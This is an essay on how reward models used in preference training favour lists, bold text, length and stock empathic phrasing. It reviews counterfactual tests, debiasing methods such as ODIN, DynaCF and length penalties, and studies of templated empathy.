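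Zhang and colleagues say the biases in UltraFeedback are weaker. They suggest this is because its GPT-4 judge had to score helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following rather than give a general preference. Their table supports this for bold text and for length, where preferred answers are 13% longer than rejected ones, compared with 20% in human votes. But the gap for lists is 6.6 points, close to the 7.2 points in human votes, and in the preprint it was 10.9 points, clearly larger than the human gap. Detailed scoring criteria may therefore not remove a preference for lists, and a designer who relies on them would need to check.

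These percentages also don't show how often the answer with a list won. Pairs in which both answers have a list, or neither does, add nothing to the gap. Suppose only one answer has a list in 30 of every 100 human pairs. A gap of 7.2 points then means that the answer with the list won in 18.6 of the 30, or 62%. If there are 50 such pairs, it won in 28.6 of them, or 57%. It's better to count these pairs directly.

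*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many leading open reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. This doesn't isolate the effect of structure, since the structured answers may also have been longer or more accurate.

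### Testing a reward model with two versions of one answer

A reward model is easier to test than a crowd of voters because it can score any pair of texts the designer writes. The designer can give it counterfactual pairs, each made of two versions of one answer that differ mainly in one feature. If the model consistently gives a higher score to the version with a list, the list is probably the reason.

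For each feature, Zhang and colleagues took 200 answers that had it and removed it, leaving the rest alone. They treat 50% as the win rate of an unbiased model. Several of the models they tested were far from it:

| Model | Wins for the version with a list | Wins for the version with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 50.5% | 98% |
| FsfairX | 68.5% | 95.5% |
| OffsetBias | 84% | 77.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 88.75% | 99.25% |
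| Pairwise model (Llama 3 8B) | 93.5% | 97% |

With 200 pairs, chance alone would rarely move the result for a model with no preference more than 7 points from 50%. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, has no preference between lists and plain text but nearly always prefers bold, so passing one formatting test is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce other biases. The retraining lowered its preference for bold but raised its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%. A team should therefore repeat the whole set of tests after every correction.

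Zhang and colleagues also tested Zephyr, a model trained on UltraFeedback. Their main table gives the list version a win rate of 50%, but the detailed results in their appendix give 82%. Until someone resolves the difference, the Zephyr result can't support their claim that UltraFeedback teaches models to ignore lists.

It is hard to make two versions of an answer that differ only in formatting. A language model that turns prose into a list may also tidy the grammar or drop a qualification, and the reward model may respond to those changes instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduce this problem by having GPT-4o rewrite the original answer to add structure, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites and ignore the original, so both versions contain most of the incidental changes GPT-4o makes.

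The paper's printed instruction for removing structure is the same as the one for removing flattery, probably by mistake. A team repeating the experiment should write its own instruction for removing structure and read a sample of the results.

*SteerRM* (2026) uses a stricter pair, in which the plain version has the same words without the formatting marks. This pair is good for testing whether the marks themselves raise the score. But a list without its markers can be a run of disconnected fragments, which a reward model might reasonably score lower. To test whether the model scores a list above good prose, the designer needs a plain version rewritten with connecting words, even though those words can change the meaning a little.

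Bharadwaj and colleagues summarise the results with two rates:

skew rate = pairs in which the model prefers the structured version / all pairs

miscalibration rate = pairs in which the model and most people choose differently / all pairs

The skew rate needs no human votes, but it can't show whether people share the preference. For the miscalibration rate, three people judged each pair, and the rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model disagreed with the majority. Suppose a model picks the list in 9 pairs out of 10 and people pick it in 8. If people chose prose in the one pair where the model did, and in one other, the miscalibration rate is 10%. If they chose the list in that pair and prose in two others, it is 30%, although the skew rates are still 90% for the model and 80% for people.

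The team tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data, with 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, which looks like a severe bias. But people preferred it about as often. Miscalibration was lower for structure than for any of the other four features, at about 15% in the main results and 12.6% in a later part of the paper. For vague answers and for jargon it was above 50%. (The AI judges in the study had another weakness, a much stronger liking for flattery than people had.)

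The questions partly explain this. Each of the 100 was a single sentence ending in a question mark, and a list is often a good answer to questions like "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" None was a long message from someone in distress. The result is good evidence that people like lists in answers to short factual questions, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the rest of the style table.

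Reward models can also have low miscalibration without having learned when a list helps. If people chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, a rule that always picked the list would disagree with them only 10.5% of the time. The reward models did no better than this rule, though with 100 questions a difference of a few points could be chance. A designer who wants a reward that depends on the request should compare the reward model with this rule before calling it well calibrated.

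The results for length are more worrying, because the reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and people only 33.7%. This seems to contradict the Arena votes, where longer answers did better. The difference is probably that longer Arena answers often have more content, whereas GPT-4o lengthened these answers under an instruction to change nothing else. People may vote for long answers because of the extra content, but a reward model trained on their votes can learn to reward length itself.

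Two other tests deliberately set formatting against quality. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench as having three versions of each correct and incorrect answer: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. In the easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard pairs the incorrect one does. A reward model that scores answers on their content should do well on both, so a large drop from the easy pairs to the hard ones shows that it relies heavily on style.

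*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a similar test from real votes. In each of the 1,000 pairs in its Arena-StyleConflict set, the voter chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The set helps identify models that always prefer the longer answer, but a model that always prefers the shorter one would get a perfect score. A designer should therefore add a matching set of pairs in which the voter chose the longer answer.

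### How training enlarges a small preference

A reward model can learn to prefer lists or bold text from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing either from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. The preference for lists rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

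The experiment makes the preference unusually easy to learn because the added lists always win and no other pair contradicts them, whereas in ordinary data lists lose fairly often. Still, a team that buys a small batch of preference pairs from a new supplier should check it for formatting before mixing it in, even if it would make up less than 1% of the total.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how large the effect on the reward could be. Suppose a reward model learns nothing from the Skywork pairs except that structured answers win 65.5% of the time. The difference in score that predicts this rate is:

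ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64

Suppose a prose answer would score 0.5 higher than a list if the formatting were equal. With its formatting bonus of 0.64, the list scores 0.14 higher instead. If β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.1, and the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, the ideal policy would write the list about four times as often as the better prose answer.

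The 0.64 is probably too high for the effect of lists alone, because it also includes the effect of any extra length or accuracy in the structured answers. The Arena regression gives lists a much smaller weight, although its units are different. But a bonus of 0.64 would be enough to reverse a real difference in quality. A designer can estimate the actual bonus by averaging the score differences across counterfactual pairs.

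Best-of-n sampling can increase the effect further. For example, if 40% of a model's drafts are lists, the drafts are independent and a list always scores higher than prose, best-of-8 would return a list 98% of the time (1 − 0.6^8).

Real reward models also respond to quality, which weakens the effect a lot. If lists get a bonus of 0.64 and the quality of drafts varies with a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale, best-of-8 returns a list about 62% of the time. Zhang and colleagues measured an even smaller change. They drew up to 256 answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B and selected among them using a reward model deliberately biased towards lists and bold text. The share of lists among the selected answers rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. One likely reason is that drafts for the same prompt resemble each other. If all 256 answers to a question are lists, or none are, selecting among them can't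 change the share of lists.

Training can increase formatting more than selection can, because it changes the drafts themselves. Zhang and colleagues started with a model that used lists in 27% of its replies and bold text in 0.4%, and trained it with the same biased reward model. One round of DPO, on pairs labelled by the reward model, raised lists to 44.8% and bold text to 4.2%. In iterative DPO, the model writes new replies after each round, the reward model labels them, and training continues on the new pairs. With the same number of prompts, this raised lists to 55.6% and bold text to 26.9%. PPO raised them to 46.9% and 22.7%.

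Bold text was almost absent at the start but appeared in more than a quarter of replies after three rounds. Its use grows with repeated rounds because once a model starts to use bold text, the reward model has more replies with bold text to choose from.

Ordinary preference data may be enough to cause a similar increase without the deliberate bias. Zhang and colleagues list two comparable models that other teams trained from the same starting point with ordinary reward models, and these used lists in 48.7% and 57.4% of their replies. The usual benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1% during iterative DPO. Some of that gain may be real improvement, and some may come from GPT-4's preference for lists and bold text, which adjusting for length doesn't remove. A team should therefore plot the share of replies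 with lists and bold text alongside the reward during training.

### Whether a vote for a list is a mistake

Zhang et al. and Bharadwaj et al. use different standards to judge reward models. Zhang et al. expect an unbiased model to choose the list in about half of the pairs, because the content is the same. Bharadwaj et al. expect it to choose the list about as often as people do. A model that picks the list 89.5% of the time is badly biased by Zhang et al.'s standard but almost ideal by Bharadwaj et al.'s.

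The 50% standard is too strict for a designer who accepts that formatting can help. For someone resetting a router, a numbered list is better than a paragraph with the same words, and a reward model should score it higher. The human standard is too lenient because it counts any preference as correct if enough people share it. The style table offers a more useful target, with a high rate for steps and a low one for people who want to be heard, but it relies on the designer's judgement, which may be wrong where it differs from the votes.

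Votes can't show whether a list was useful or only looked thorough, because the label doesn't record why someone chose it. One voter may pick a packing list because she plans to tick off the items, and another may pick five tips about hospice because they look thorough. Agreement among voters doesn't help much, since people can share the same shortcut. *Search Arena* (2025) compared users' votes with those of three experts on 100 examples and found 68% agreement, excluding ties. Chance would give 50%, so the votes aren't random, but the paper doesn't treat the preferred answer as objectively correct.

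Some evidence suggests that people's style preferences depend on what they ask. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length counted for more in people's ratings when their prompts were longer or the topic was controversial. A reward that removed every preference for length would lose this information, and removing every preference for lists may have a similar effect.

To find out whether a particular preference is a mistake, a team has to see what happens when people use the answer. For the router, the team could give one group a list and another group a paragraph, and record how many in each get back online. If the list works no better, the votes for it reflected its appearance. The hospice reply is harder to test, because the team would have to ask the parent the next day whether it had helped, and the parent would have read only one version.

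## Correcting the reward for length and formatting

A designer who decides that some votes for lists are mistakes can correct them in the preference pairs, in the reward model's training, in the finished score, or in the form that raters fill in. The choice depends partly on access. A team that trains its own reward model can change the data, but a team using someone else's may only be able to adjust the scores it produces. The main danger is overcorrection, because most of these methods treat formatting as worthless even for the requests where it is useful.

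### Changing the preference pairs

The simplest remedy is to delete every training pair that contains a list or bold text. Zhang and colleagues tried this and lost 57% of their data. The resulting reward model had almost no bias toward either feature, but its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety questions and from 71.4% to 64.4% on difficult chat.

Counterfactual data augmentation adds training pairs to correct how a reward model scores a particular feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had the feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add it, for example by turning the answer into a list. The researchers then trained the reward model further on a mix of ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena and new pairs in which the original chosen answer was marked as better than the rewritten one.

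Across five features, average miscalibration (disagreement with the majority of human judges) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between models and people in how often they chose the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and RewardBench scores barely changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell 17.1. For structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward models had already been choosing lists about as often as people did, and the new pairs made them choose lists too rarely. With 100 test questions, some of the rise could be chance, but one would expect a rise because the response with the list is always the rejected one in the added pairs.

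These pairs are also an indirect way to teach a model about lists. The losing answer was already worse before GPT-4o reformatted it, so the model can often rank the pair correctly from the content alone.

Another option is to keep the pairs and change how much each one counts. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit the chosen answer with simple rules that neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone, and check how far the reward model's preference moves:

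s = average change in the score gap + μ × share of edits that reverse the preference

weight of the pair = max(0.1, 1 − s)

A well-formatted winning response keeps its full weight if the model would prefer it just as strongly without the formatting. The weights have to be updated as the model learns. Computing them only once, before training, lowered accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, from 41.3% to 38.5%. Updating them continually raised it to 50.0%.

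DynaCF has a drawback if the designer thinks lists sometimes help. Suppose a voter chose the numbered router instructions because they were numbered. Removing the numbers would change the score a lot, so DynaCF would give this pair less weight, even though pairs like it teach a model when a list is useful.

*Patterning in Practice* sets the training pairs' weights by working backwards from a desired change in benchmark results. The method estimates how increasing each training pair's weight would change the reward model's errors on RM-Bench's easy and hard pairs, and collects these effects in a matrix χ. The designer specifies a target change dμ, here better results on the hard pairs and worse results on the easy ones. Applying the pseudo-inverse of χ to dμ gives the new weights, and the team retrains the model with them.

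Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on the easy ones. These changes partly reflect training for the test, since the target came from RM-Bench. RewardBench 2 is a fairer check, and accuracy on it fell by 1.4 points. A version with finer targets lost less accuracy on the easy pairs but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. Still, the designer can inspect the weights. When accuracy collapsed on safety questions that deserved an answer, the researchers traced the problem to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing them.

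### Separating style from quality inside the reward model

ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and discards the length output before training the policy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, train both on the ordinary votes, with the total reward r = r_Q + r_L, and minimise:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ_L · [ |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length) ] + λ_O · |W_Q · W_L|

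The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. In the second, ρ is the correlation across a batch of replies, and training pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. The third makes the two outputs, whose weights are W_Q and W_L, use different directions in the model's internal representation. The team fixes the size of the weights so that the model can't satisfy the extra terms by shrinking W_Q to zero.

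ODIN reduced the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out votes fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Despite the near-zero correlation, ODIN still often scored the longer answer higher when people had preferred the shorter one. It matched their preference in 45.4% of these cases, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary reward model and 50% for random guessing.

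Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to lists and bold text by replacing length with a count of list items or bold words. Bold text was so rare that many batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable. The researchers solved most of this problem by grouping the pairs that contained the feature and skipping the correlation term for batches without it. Before the correction, in pairs that differed only in the feature, the version with a list won 92.5% of the time and the version with bold text 89.0%. Correcting both together brought these rates to 53.0% and 50.5%, with little loss on RewardBench. That meets the researchers' 50% standard, which is too strict for requests that call for steps.

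A team can also correct a finished reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, asked a model for short and long correct answers to the same maths questions, averaging 171 and 477 words. They averaged the reward model's internal activations for each group and took the difference as a "length direction" p, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from every new activation h:

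h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers count this as no meaningful loss because they allowed a margin of five points. That margin is rather generous, since the top five models on the leaderboard differ by about that much.

Fein and colleagues also found that some existing reward models overcorrect for length. An older model favoured long answers, but several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalised long answers so much that a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. Fein and colleagues therefore want length to make no difference between equally correct answers, which is a better goal than making the reward unrelated to length. It's hard to apply, though, to something like a letter of condolence, which can't simply be judged correct or incorrect.

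### Subtracting a fitted style effect

Evaluators have a simpler method. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate comes from a logistic regression on the judge's choices, with a term for the difference in length. Setting that term to zero predicts how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. A designer can do something similar to a reward by fitting a curve b for the average score at each length and subtracting it:

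corrected reward = r(x, y) − b(length of y)

A fixed length penalty is the special case where b is a straight line with a slope chosen by hand. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares both approaches with its own method, which finds the neurons most closely related to five surface features, including length and bold text but not lists, and holds those neurons at their median values.

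The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench before and after correction. A model that ignored style should do about equally well on easy and hard pairs.

| Correction | Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length penalty | FsfairX | 88.4% → 82.4% | 49.8% → 59.6% | Shinoda and colleagues |
| Fitted length curve | FsfairX | 88.4% → 59.6% | 49.8% → 80.1% | Shinoda and colleagues |
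| Fitted length curve | GRM | 86.7% → 69.5% | 45.7% → 67.0% | Shinoda and colleagues |
| Neurons held at median | FsfairX | 88.4% → 89.0% | 49.8% → 49.0% | Shinoda and colleagues |
| Weights from benchmark targets | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 73.6% | 42.4% → 56.6% | *Patterning in Practice* |
| Weights from style sensitivity | Qwen3-4B | 91.3% → 91.1% | 41.3% → 50.0% | Liu and colleagues |

The fitted curve worked almost perfectly for GRM but badly for FsfairX, which then scored the plainer answer higher even when it was wrong. Holding neurons at their median avoided this trade-off, mainly because it changed very little. DynaCF did best, with a clear gain on hard pairs and almost no loss on easy ones, but it started from a different model and different data, so the rows aren't a fair comparison.

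Fitting one curve across many requests is also a problem because reward scores are only comparable between replies to the same message, and the curve mixes short replies about dates with long replies about tax. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested a published correction of this kind on five reward models. On AlpacaEval questions, the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among replies to the same question, the four newer models now favoured shorter replies, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction. Since a policy learns by comparing replies to the same message, a designer should check the correlation within each message and pay little attention to the overall figure.

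### When the reward model learns a template

A reward model can also favour the format of replies to one kind of request when it scores replies to another. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this to the constant C(x) that a reward model can add to every score for message x without changing the predicted votes. If every reply to a request for an essay is in essay form, the model can tie that constant to the essay format instead of the request. The votes won't reveal the error, because voters only compare essays with other essays.

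The error appears when the policy writes something unusual. Wang and colleagues asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model scored a technical article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15. To fix this, they add a small output that predicts C, the average score of replies to a prompt, from the prompt alone. During training they penalize the squared distance between each reply's score and C, and afterwards they subtract C from the reward. The retrained model scored the advertisement higher.

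The subtraction can't have changed the order, since C is the same for every reply to the prompt. If the correction is responsible, the added training penalty must have changed the order. The subtraction may make policy training more stable, but applying it to an existing reward model would leave the ranking of replies to each message unchanged.

A more direct remedy is to show raters several formats for the same request, including unsuitable ones. If every reply to a "how do I" message in the training data is a headed list, the reward model gets no examples of raters preferring prose to a list for such messages. It will then probably treat "I don't know how to start" in the hospice message the same way.

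### Asking raters for separate scores

Designers can also ask raters for separate scores before an overall one, but results for UltraFeedback and ArmoRM suggest this doesn't reliably remove a preference for lists or bold text.

One possible reason is that none of the four qualities scored in UltraFeedback concerns layout. A rater who likes the look of a list can only express this by raising another score, probably helpfulness. Asking separately whether the layout suits what the person will do with the reply would give that preference its own place, and the designer could then weight it differently for each kind of request:

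reward = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · fit with the situation + w₃(request) · layout

Raters who like a reply may score it higher on every quality, even when asked about each one separately. An easy way to check is to show two groups of raters the same answer, formatted as a list for only one group, and compare their accuracy scores. If the list version scores higher, asking separately hasn't removed the bias.

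### Fixed penalties and penalties that depend on the request

The main objection to a uniform penalty on lists is that it also penalizes the helpful ones. In an example with invented numbers, a user asks for a guide to installing a printer, and the reward model correctly scores a numbered guide 0.3 above a paragraph with the same steps. For the hospice message, it wrongly scores the list of tips with headings 0.5 above the prose reply that suggests words to say, because the tips look more thorough.

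A fixed penalty has to be larger than 0.5 to correct the hospice ranking and smaller than 0.3 to preserve the installation ranking, so no fixed penalty gets both right. With a penalty of 0.9, the results are:

| Request | List's lead before correction | With a fixed penalty of 0.9 | With a penalty that depends on the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a printer | +0.3 | −0.6 (wrong) | +0.3 (penalty 0) |
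| Telling a child about the hospice | +0.5 | −0.4 (right) | −0.4 (penalty 0.9) |

Policy training magnifies the mistake. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either version, the fixed penalty makes the ideal policy about 400 times (e^6) more likely to write the installation guide as a paragraph than as a numbered list.

The request-dependent version is:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ(x) · list(y)

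Here list(y) is 1 if the reply contains a list and 0 otherwise, and λ(x) comes from the row of the style table that fits the request. The designer can estimate λ for each row from votes. Suppose careful raters compare list and prose versions of replies to messages like the hospice one, and choose the list 40% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a target lead of ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. The reward model currently gives the list a lead of 0.5, so λ should be 0.9.

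The classifier that assigns each message to a row will make mistakes. If it files the message about the stolen passport under "to be heard", the correction penalises the numbered steps that the person needs. Weighting each row's λ by the classifier's probability for that row limits the harm. A fixed penalty needs no classifier and is easier to audit, so a small one may be reasonable for an assistant whose users rarely need steps. For a general assistant, the case for λ(x) is stronger, but no published experiment appears to have compared the two for lists.

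Counterfactual pairs can teach the same distinction without a classifier. Each pair would present the same content as a list and as prose, with the list preferred for installation guides and the prose preferred for the hospice message.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, give some reason to doubt that a reward model could learn all this from enough ordinary votes. They trained 25 small reward models on different subsets of the same votes, then compared how well the models ranked a pair when it was in the training data and when it wasn't. The models learned a general rule that longer, more compliant answers win, and memorised many of the exceptions individually. They applied the general rule to new pairs.

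They also memorised incidental details of how the data was collected. In PRISM, one of the strongest influences on what they memorised was which language model wrote each answer. In another dataset, it was the wave in which the researchers recruited the voter. Verhoeven and colleagues describe these as associations rather than proven causes, and they still regard the overuse of simple cues as an open problem. A designer who adds a few dozen hospice-like pairs should therefore test on messages from different people, with replies from different models, because success on the added pairs could come from memorisation.

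### Whether the trained policy changes

Better benchmark scores matter only if the assistant's replies improve, and there is reasonable evidence that correcting the reward for length can improve them. GPT-4 rated policies trained with ODIN above policies trained with an ordinary reward model at most comparable lengths, even when the ordinary runs also used length penalties. In a small study with three length-matched comparisons of 60 prompts each, eight college students preferred ODIN's replies on balance in all three.

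Shinoda and colleagues tested a cruder correction, a fixed length penalty. They used GRM to label training pairs for Llama 3 8B, and the penalty made the trained model's answers 28% shorter. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, but its plain win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. The plain win rate may have fallen because the judge favors long answers or because the shorter answers lost useful content, and the win rates alone don't show which.

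*Reward Bias Substitution* gives clearer evidence of harm. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty had neither effect. One plausible explanation is that the model drops hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" first, because they use up tokens and reward models already tend to score replies with hedges lower.

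Correcting for length can also turn a trend towards shorter answers into one towards longer answers. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports four training runs on maths problems, each with a different share of a fitted length curve subtracted from the reward. The policy's answers became 35.2% shorter without correction and 33.6% longer with the full correction. In the two runs with intermediate corrections, length changed by −4.2% and +12.8%. The policy was exploiting whatever dependence on length remained in the reward, whether it favoured shorter or longer answers.

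The evidence on formatting is thinner. Zhang and colleagues used their corrected reward model to re-rank existing assistants, but didn't train a policy with it. They did train one with the reward model whose training data contained no lists or bold text. That reward model showed almost no preference for lists on paired answers, yet the policy still used more lists and bold text than before. Lists may have come with other qualities that raised the reward, such as detail.

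It is not known whether a policy kept from using lists would switch to headers or bold text. The closest evidence is about reward models. OffsetBias preferred lists more strongly after it was retrained to remove other biases. Lamparth and colleagues found that bias shifted from length to confidence. They found no significant change in sycophancy, and they didn't count lists. They also reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported in enough detail to rule out such a shift.

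They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can rule it out, because the same corrected reward can have different effects on different starting models. They recommend training or best-of-n selection with at least two starting models, while tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. If the correction targets lists, the team should also count headers, bold text and emojis in the new replies, and check the paragraphs that replaced the lists for leftover fragments.

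## Finding templated empathy in what people and reward models prefer

Reply B in the hospice example has no formatting, so correcting a reward for formatting wouldn't change it. Each of its sentences is reasonable by itself, so a reader who sees the reply once may not notice anything wrong. To find templated empathy, a designer has to compare what the sentences do, and in what order, across many replies.

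### Ten tactics and a common order

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, developed a method for finding templated empathy. They collected 3,265 replies from six language models and 1,290 from people, all responding to Reddit posts that sought support. They split each reply into phrases and gave each phrase one of ten labels, which they call tactics. The examples below apply their definitions to the hospice message.

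| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry." |
| Validation | V | "Anyone would find this hard." |
| Paraphrasing | P | "You have to tell your nine-year-old tonight." |
| Empowerment | E | "You know your child better than anyone." |
| Advice | A | "Start with what has changed." |
| Information | I | "Many hospices offer family counselling." |
| Reappraisal | R | "They'll remember that you told them yourself." |
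| Self-disclosure | – | "I had to tell my son the same thing." |
| Assistance | – | "I can help you write the first sentence." |
| Questioning | – | "How close are they to their grandfather?" |

In Study 1, three models and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field replied to 101 posts. Another 500 people rated the replies for empathy on a five-point scale without knowing who wrote them. The models averaged 4.14 to 4.20 and the human writers 3.71. Study 2 used three newer models and 1,000 posts. Its human replies were the top-voted Reddit comments of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling.

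In Study 1, model and human replies both typically contained between five and six different tactics, but the models' replies were much more alike than the human ones. Each model paraphrased in at least 97% of its replies, validated in at least 90% and gave advice in at least 89%. The models asked questions in at most 11% of replies and never shared an experience of their own, which the human writers did in 17% of replies. An assistant has good reason not to share personal experiences, since it would have to invent them, but that reason doesn't apply to asking questions.

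To describe the order of the tactics, the team used a regular expression, a formula that programmers use to search for patterns in text:

`X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

In this pattern, a question mark makes an element optional and a plus sign means "one or more". X? allows the reply to open with one emotional expression. [PV]+ requires paraphrases or validations, in any order. [XE]? allows one emotional expression or one statement of empowerment. [AIP]+ requires advice, information or further paraphrasing. A reply that says sorry, describes the problem back to the person, calls their feelings understandable and suggests a walk would fit.

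In reply B, a single label can decide whether the pattern matches. "I'm so sorry" is X, "you're going through this" is a thin paraphrase (P), and the second sentence is validation (V). If "I hope you can be gentle with yourself" counts as advice (A) and "You don't have to face this alone" as validation, the sequence is XPVAV. The pattern matches the first four of these five tactics, so coverage is 80%. But the team's codebook also lists hopes as emotional expressions (X). With that label, the sequence is XPVXV, and the pattern doesn't match at all because nothing can fill its last slot.

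The pattern is also loose. A validation followed by a paraphrase is enough to match it, since a paraphrase can fill the last slot. It describes the order of tactics rather than their wording, so a reply that mentions the move on Monday, the child's age and the few hours left could match just as well as a generic one. Gueorguieva and colleagues say that the models' replies usually refer back to what the person wrote.

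### How often replies follow the pattern

The team also tested a longer template that continues with `[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`, so the reply alternates between comfort and advice after the opening. Replies that end where a shorter version of the template ends also count as matches.

| Writer | Short pattern matches | Long template matches | Tactics the long template covers in a matching reply |
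|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: people | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Study 2: Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 32B | 62% | 60% | 81% |

The team found the patterns in Study 1's replies, so Study 2 is the fairer test. The models' replies still match the pattern far more often than the Reddit commenters' do. But 68% of the commenters described an experience of their own, which the pattern doesn't include. A reply that opens with "This happened to me too" can't match, however conventional the rest is.

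The gap is much smaller in Study 1, where people matched the short pattern 61% of the time. This may be partly because writers were told they could first identify what the narrator was feeling, which is close to how the template starts. The team also couldn't rule out that some writers used AI.

The comparison has other limits. It compares one model's habits with those of many people, but any single person may have a favourite formula too. Each of the 27 writers produced at least ten replies, so someone could check this. All the models received the same short prompt, which asked for an empathic reply of 100 to 150 words. That length leaves little room for variety, and asking for one complete reply discourages questions. The word limit can't explain everything, though, since GPT-4 Turbo ignored it and averaged 234 words. One of its replies, to someone whose anger at a video game had led to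 self-harm, put six numbered strategies with bold headings between sympathetic sentences. The labelling also merges neighbouring phrases that use the same tactic, so a run of ten tips counts the same as one.

Gueorguieva and colleagues describe the template without judging whether it is good or bad. They suggest that it explains why people like the models' replies, but the ratings can't establish that, because they compare replies by who wrote them, not by whether they follow the template. A better test would compare the ratings of human replies that fit the long template with the ratings of those that don't.

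### Why votes might favour stock sympathy

Preference training could produce such a template. A familiar phrase such as "your feelings are valid" is easy to read and hard to object to, so the reward model learns a small bonus for it, and the policy then uses it with everyone. Neither the rater nor the usual reward model can detect the repetition, because each evaluates one reply to one message at a time.

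This last step follows from how the reward works, but the claim that raters like familiar wording needs evidence. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias. They measure how typical a reply is by its probability under a base model, which has only learned to predict text and hasn't yet become an assistant. They then write the reward as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

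Here r_true is how useful reply y really is for message x, π_ref is the base model's probability for the reply, and α is the weight raters give to typicality. The full formula also has a noise term. To estimate α, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset that scores correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Within these pairs, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

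These numbers don't prove that raters like familiarity for its own sake. They may prefer the more typical of two equally correct answers because it is clearer or more complete. The test also didn't involve comforting anyone.

If the bias is real, training strengthens it. With this reward, the ideal policy becomes:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · e^(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful replies, the policy raises each starting probability to the power γ and rescales. If γ is 2, a phrase that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely.

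The team estimated α = 0.57 from the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. For a reply of 100 tokens, the equivalent α is 0.0057. With β = 0.1, this gives a γ of only 1.06, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7. A γ of 1.06 can still matter, because small differences add up over a reply. Suppose the tokens of stock replies have a log probability 0.5 higher on average than those of equally useful but rarer replies. If α is on the Bradley-Terry scale, the stock replies gain 0.57 × 0.5 ≈ 0.29 in reward, and training multiplies their odds by e^2.85, or about 17.

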